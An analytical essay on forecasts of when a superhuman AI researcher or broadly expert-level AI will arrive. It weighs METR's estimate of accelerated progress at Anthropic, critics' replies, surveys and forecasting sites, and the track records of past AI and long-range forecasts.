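Within 12 weeks, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved about three years closer. The reason for the change in November was METR's assessment of Anthropic. He had not ruled out 2027 before then. In August he gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. But a median that can move by three years because of one report is a poor basis for plans that are hard to reverse.

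### The November update as a worked case

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Without AI, the remaining 20% of the increase would have brought the pace to 1.2 times its earlier level, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. Treating the causes as factors that multiply gives about the same answer, since 2 to the power 0.8 is also about 1.7.

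Both of METR's numbers are uncertain, and the result changes with them.

| METR's factor | Share due to AI | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (best guess) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.3 (low end) | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3 (high end) | 80% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 80% | 1.3 |

Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Three of the five results in the table do not exceed that range, so the size of the surprise depends heavily on figures that METR calls very uncertain.

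Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much work AI leads | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
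| The full model, limited to runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out further speed-up from automation, which would make them too cautious, but staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model gives a date in 2027 only if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. The methods also share evidence, because several depend on what Anthropic's staff report or on how Anthropic's own models rate the company's work. Their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be.

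The forecasters got the earliest date by running their existing model and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 40 runs in 1,000 would meet this condition. In the typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, so little remained to be done. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later because the runs they kept were then growing more slowly.

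This procedure is sound if the model is right and the world is one of its unlikely cases, but if the model is wrong, an unlikely run that matches one number may be wrong about everything that follows. The forecasters looked for the cause of their error without reaching a strong conclusion, and they call the analysis highly preliminary. Until they find the cause, the February date deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

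### What critics reply

Reactions to the same evidence ranged widely. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover expect the extreme dangers to be years away, not months.

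Tadepalli checked METR's result and largely confirmed it, but later changed his mind about what it implies. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast as usual even with no extra help from AI, according to a model by Greenblatt.

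Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers enough to explain the rest. In Greenblatt's model, an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6 requires AI to make researchers seven times as fast. If that were true, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which speeds up progress by 10% to 12%.

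This comparison understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Tadepalli also expects the true gain to be higher. But 1.24 multiplied by 1.12 is about 1.4, which is well below METR's factor for Anthropic and equal to its factor for all developers. Under Greenblatt's earlier rule of thumb, researchers would need to be only 2.4 times as fast for a speed-up of 1.6. Because these conversions differ so much, nobody can tell from staff surveys whether AI's help is large enough.

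Tadepalli notes that Google's newest Gemini models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its best public model had been far behind six months earlier. This is some further evidence that stronger internal AI is not yet the main source of progress. If it were, Google should have fallen further behind, because its AI was weaker.

A separate disagreement is about what follows the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. METR's evidence is about AI research, so it cannot show whether success there will carry over to work where data are scarce and results are hard to check. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson similarly doubts that large gains in mathematics and coding alone would transform society soon. He adds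 that if AI had greatly raised programmers' productivity, the total paid to programmers should have risen noticeably, and it has not. However, this argument is about the present, and wages can take years to respond to a new tool.

### Surveys, panels and forecasting sites

Forecasts that rely on people's judgement give dates from 2028 to 2050, and the question differs each time.

| Source | When people answered | What has to happen | Median |
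|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotics task | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | 2026 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
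| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions, and AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) published its panel's answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

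Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differences in definition. Metaculus users' forecast dates for two sets of tests were four years apart, and in the 2023 survey the dates for AI outperforming humans and for automating all labour were 69 years apart. Even with a fixed definition, the way a survey frames the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. A five-year difference between two surveys therefore may not reflect any difference of opinion.

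Survey answers can also be out of date by the time they are cited. The 2023 survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, so in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still had to cite it as the most recent large survey of experts. Its median forecast was 13 years earlier than that of a survey conducted one year before. Forecasts by Metaculus users moved much further, from about 50 years away to about five.

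Differences in definition explain less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Both ask about AI that can do almost any skilled mental work, and the institute's standard is easier in one respect, because the AI has to match a 90th-percentile professional rather than a top expert. The definition can't be the main reason the panel's date is more than twenty years later.

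The two forecasts have different conditions. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the 2050 median assumes this happens. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is about 40% and the median would be later than 2050, which widens the gap between the two forecasts.

The AI Futures Project's condition has the opposite effect, because it excludes deliberate slowdowns. Suppose Lifland gave a 30% chance to a slowdown that delayed the automated coder by many decades. His overall chance would then reach 50% only when his chance without a slowdown reached 71%. That would happen in about 2037, based on interpolation between his August median, January 2030, and his 90% point, October 2070. The condition could therefore shift his median by up to seven years, though this is an extreme case because most slowdowns would be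 shorter.

Survey dates explain a few more years of the gap. The panel answered before METR's assessment, which moved Lifland's median by about three years. Comparing forecasts from the same spring removes this difference. In April, Lifland expected an automated coder in mid-2030. Earlier in the year he had put superintelligence about two years after full automation of coding, which implies a date around 2032. That was already about 18 years before the panel's median. Conditions account for perhaps a third of the difference, and the rest is real disagreement about how soon research can run without people and how far its results will carry over to other work.

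Forecasters can also disagree when nearly everything else is equal. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland made forecasts on the same day using the same model, milestone and condition. Their medians for an automated coder were 26 months apart, and their 90th percentiles were 40 years apart. More broadly, Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training in the same organisations reach very different conclusions from the same data.

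### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Some famous forecasts expected advanced AI much too soon. In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The same year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

The forecast from the best-known long-range model of the early 2020s now looks too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train AI as capable as a person, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when that much would be available. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, though Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the growth in computing power. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's help with research to the model, and the median moved from 2053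 to 2043.

According to a diagnosis quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both forecasters assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Cotra took the 30% figure mainly from one study of a single image-recognition task. Over ten years, the first rate raises efficiency 14-fold and the second about 59,000-fold. This poorly measured input was enough to make a forecast wrong even though its other parts held up well.

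Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to a 2021 essay that described AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten calls the essay basically reasonable as a history of the following four years. The essay did expect American chip export controls about two years later than they came, and it predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not happen. The praise comes from a volunteer on Kokotajlo's next project, and people noticed the essay because its predictions had done well.

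*AI 2027* is easier to check because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual change in each measure with the predicted change. They put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in February and had raised this to about 75% by July.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
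| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The benchmark started at 72%, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in one trajectory of the project's 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in the project's published curve, which contained an error. The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately gives a median of 84%, while averaging within categories first gives about 58% to 66%.

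Second Thoughts includes a dispute about what the 65% means. One side argues that it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the estimated help from AI in research had reached only 17% of the prediction. The other side replies that revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, has since overtaken the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged AI's contribution to the pace of research to be five months ahead of the scenario. That measure had been the furthest behind nine months earlier, so either AI's help grew extraordinarily fast or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong. A single grade for the whole scenario hides this discrepancy.

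Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress, although he had meant them to continue the trend.

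The Forecasting Research Institute has judged that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. People who answered a survey at the start of 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

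Forecasters can also get the overall direction right and still misjudge which tasks AI will do well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one forecaster's error of this kind. He expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. He thinks time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as on the suite.

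### Long-range forecasts in other fields

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting and scoring experts' political and economic forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Superforecasters later proved their skill in tournaments where the questions were mostly about events within a year or so.

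*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer horizons on subjects where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

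The researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any decade, so a forecaster can start from that low rate and adjust it. People forecasting AI have no such rate for a superhuman AI researcher, because nobody has built one. The study's results are encouraging about expert knowledge in general, but they offer little evidence of how well anyone can predict when something will happen for the first time.

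In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that past forecasts of ten years or more provide surprisingly little evidence about how well people can predict that far ahead. Many are too vague to mark as right or wrong, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Without a simple forecasting method to compare against, it is also hard to tell whether a correct forecast was difficult to make. For example, a prediction in 1990 that computers would be faster in 2000 came true, but it needed no special insight.

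Even precise forecasts take a long time to produce a track record. Someone who makes ten ten-year predictions in 2026 will have only ten results by 2036. Seven correct predictions could easily be luck, since someone guessing at even odds would get seven or more right 17% of the time. It takes about 40 independent predictions to reliably distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing. Predictions about AI are far from independent, because one surprise about the pace of progress can make all of them right or wrong at once.

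### What a good short-range record leaves open

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and the first part of *AI 2027* are mainly about trends that were already under way. The later part of *AI 2027* is about AI that does its own research, which none of the graded predictions test. In the growth models described earlier, a loop that fades and a loop that explodes differ by 13% in algorithmic efficiency after one year, so a forecaster with the wrong model of the loop can still score very well at first.

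Skill at one kind of forecasting may not carry over to another. Superforecasters, who had the best records in geopolitics, had some of the worst on recent AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between how accurate participants in its 2022 tournament were over the first few years and what they believed about long-term risks. If the same holds for timelines, identifying who best predicted last year's benchmark results will not settle whether a forecast of 2027 or 2050 is more credible.

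Forecasters who habitually predict rapid change can also do well for a time even if they don't understand its causes. They did well in 2025 and 2026, when AI progress was faster than most people expected. The same habit would have produced a poor record in the 1970s, when funding for AI shrank after promised results failed to appear. Distinguishing insight from luck would require forecasts from the same people through at least one real slowdown, and the field has not had one since most of them began tracking their accuracy.
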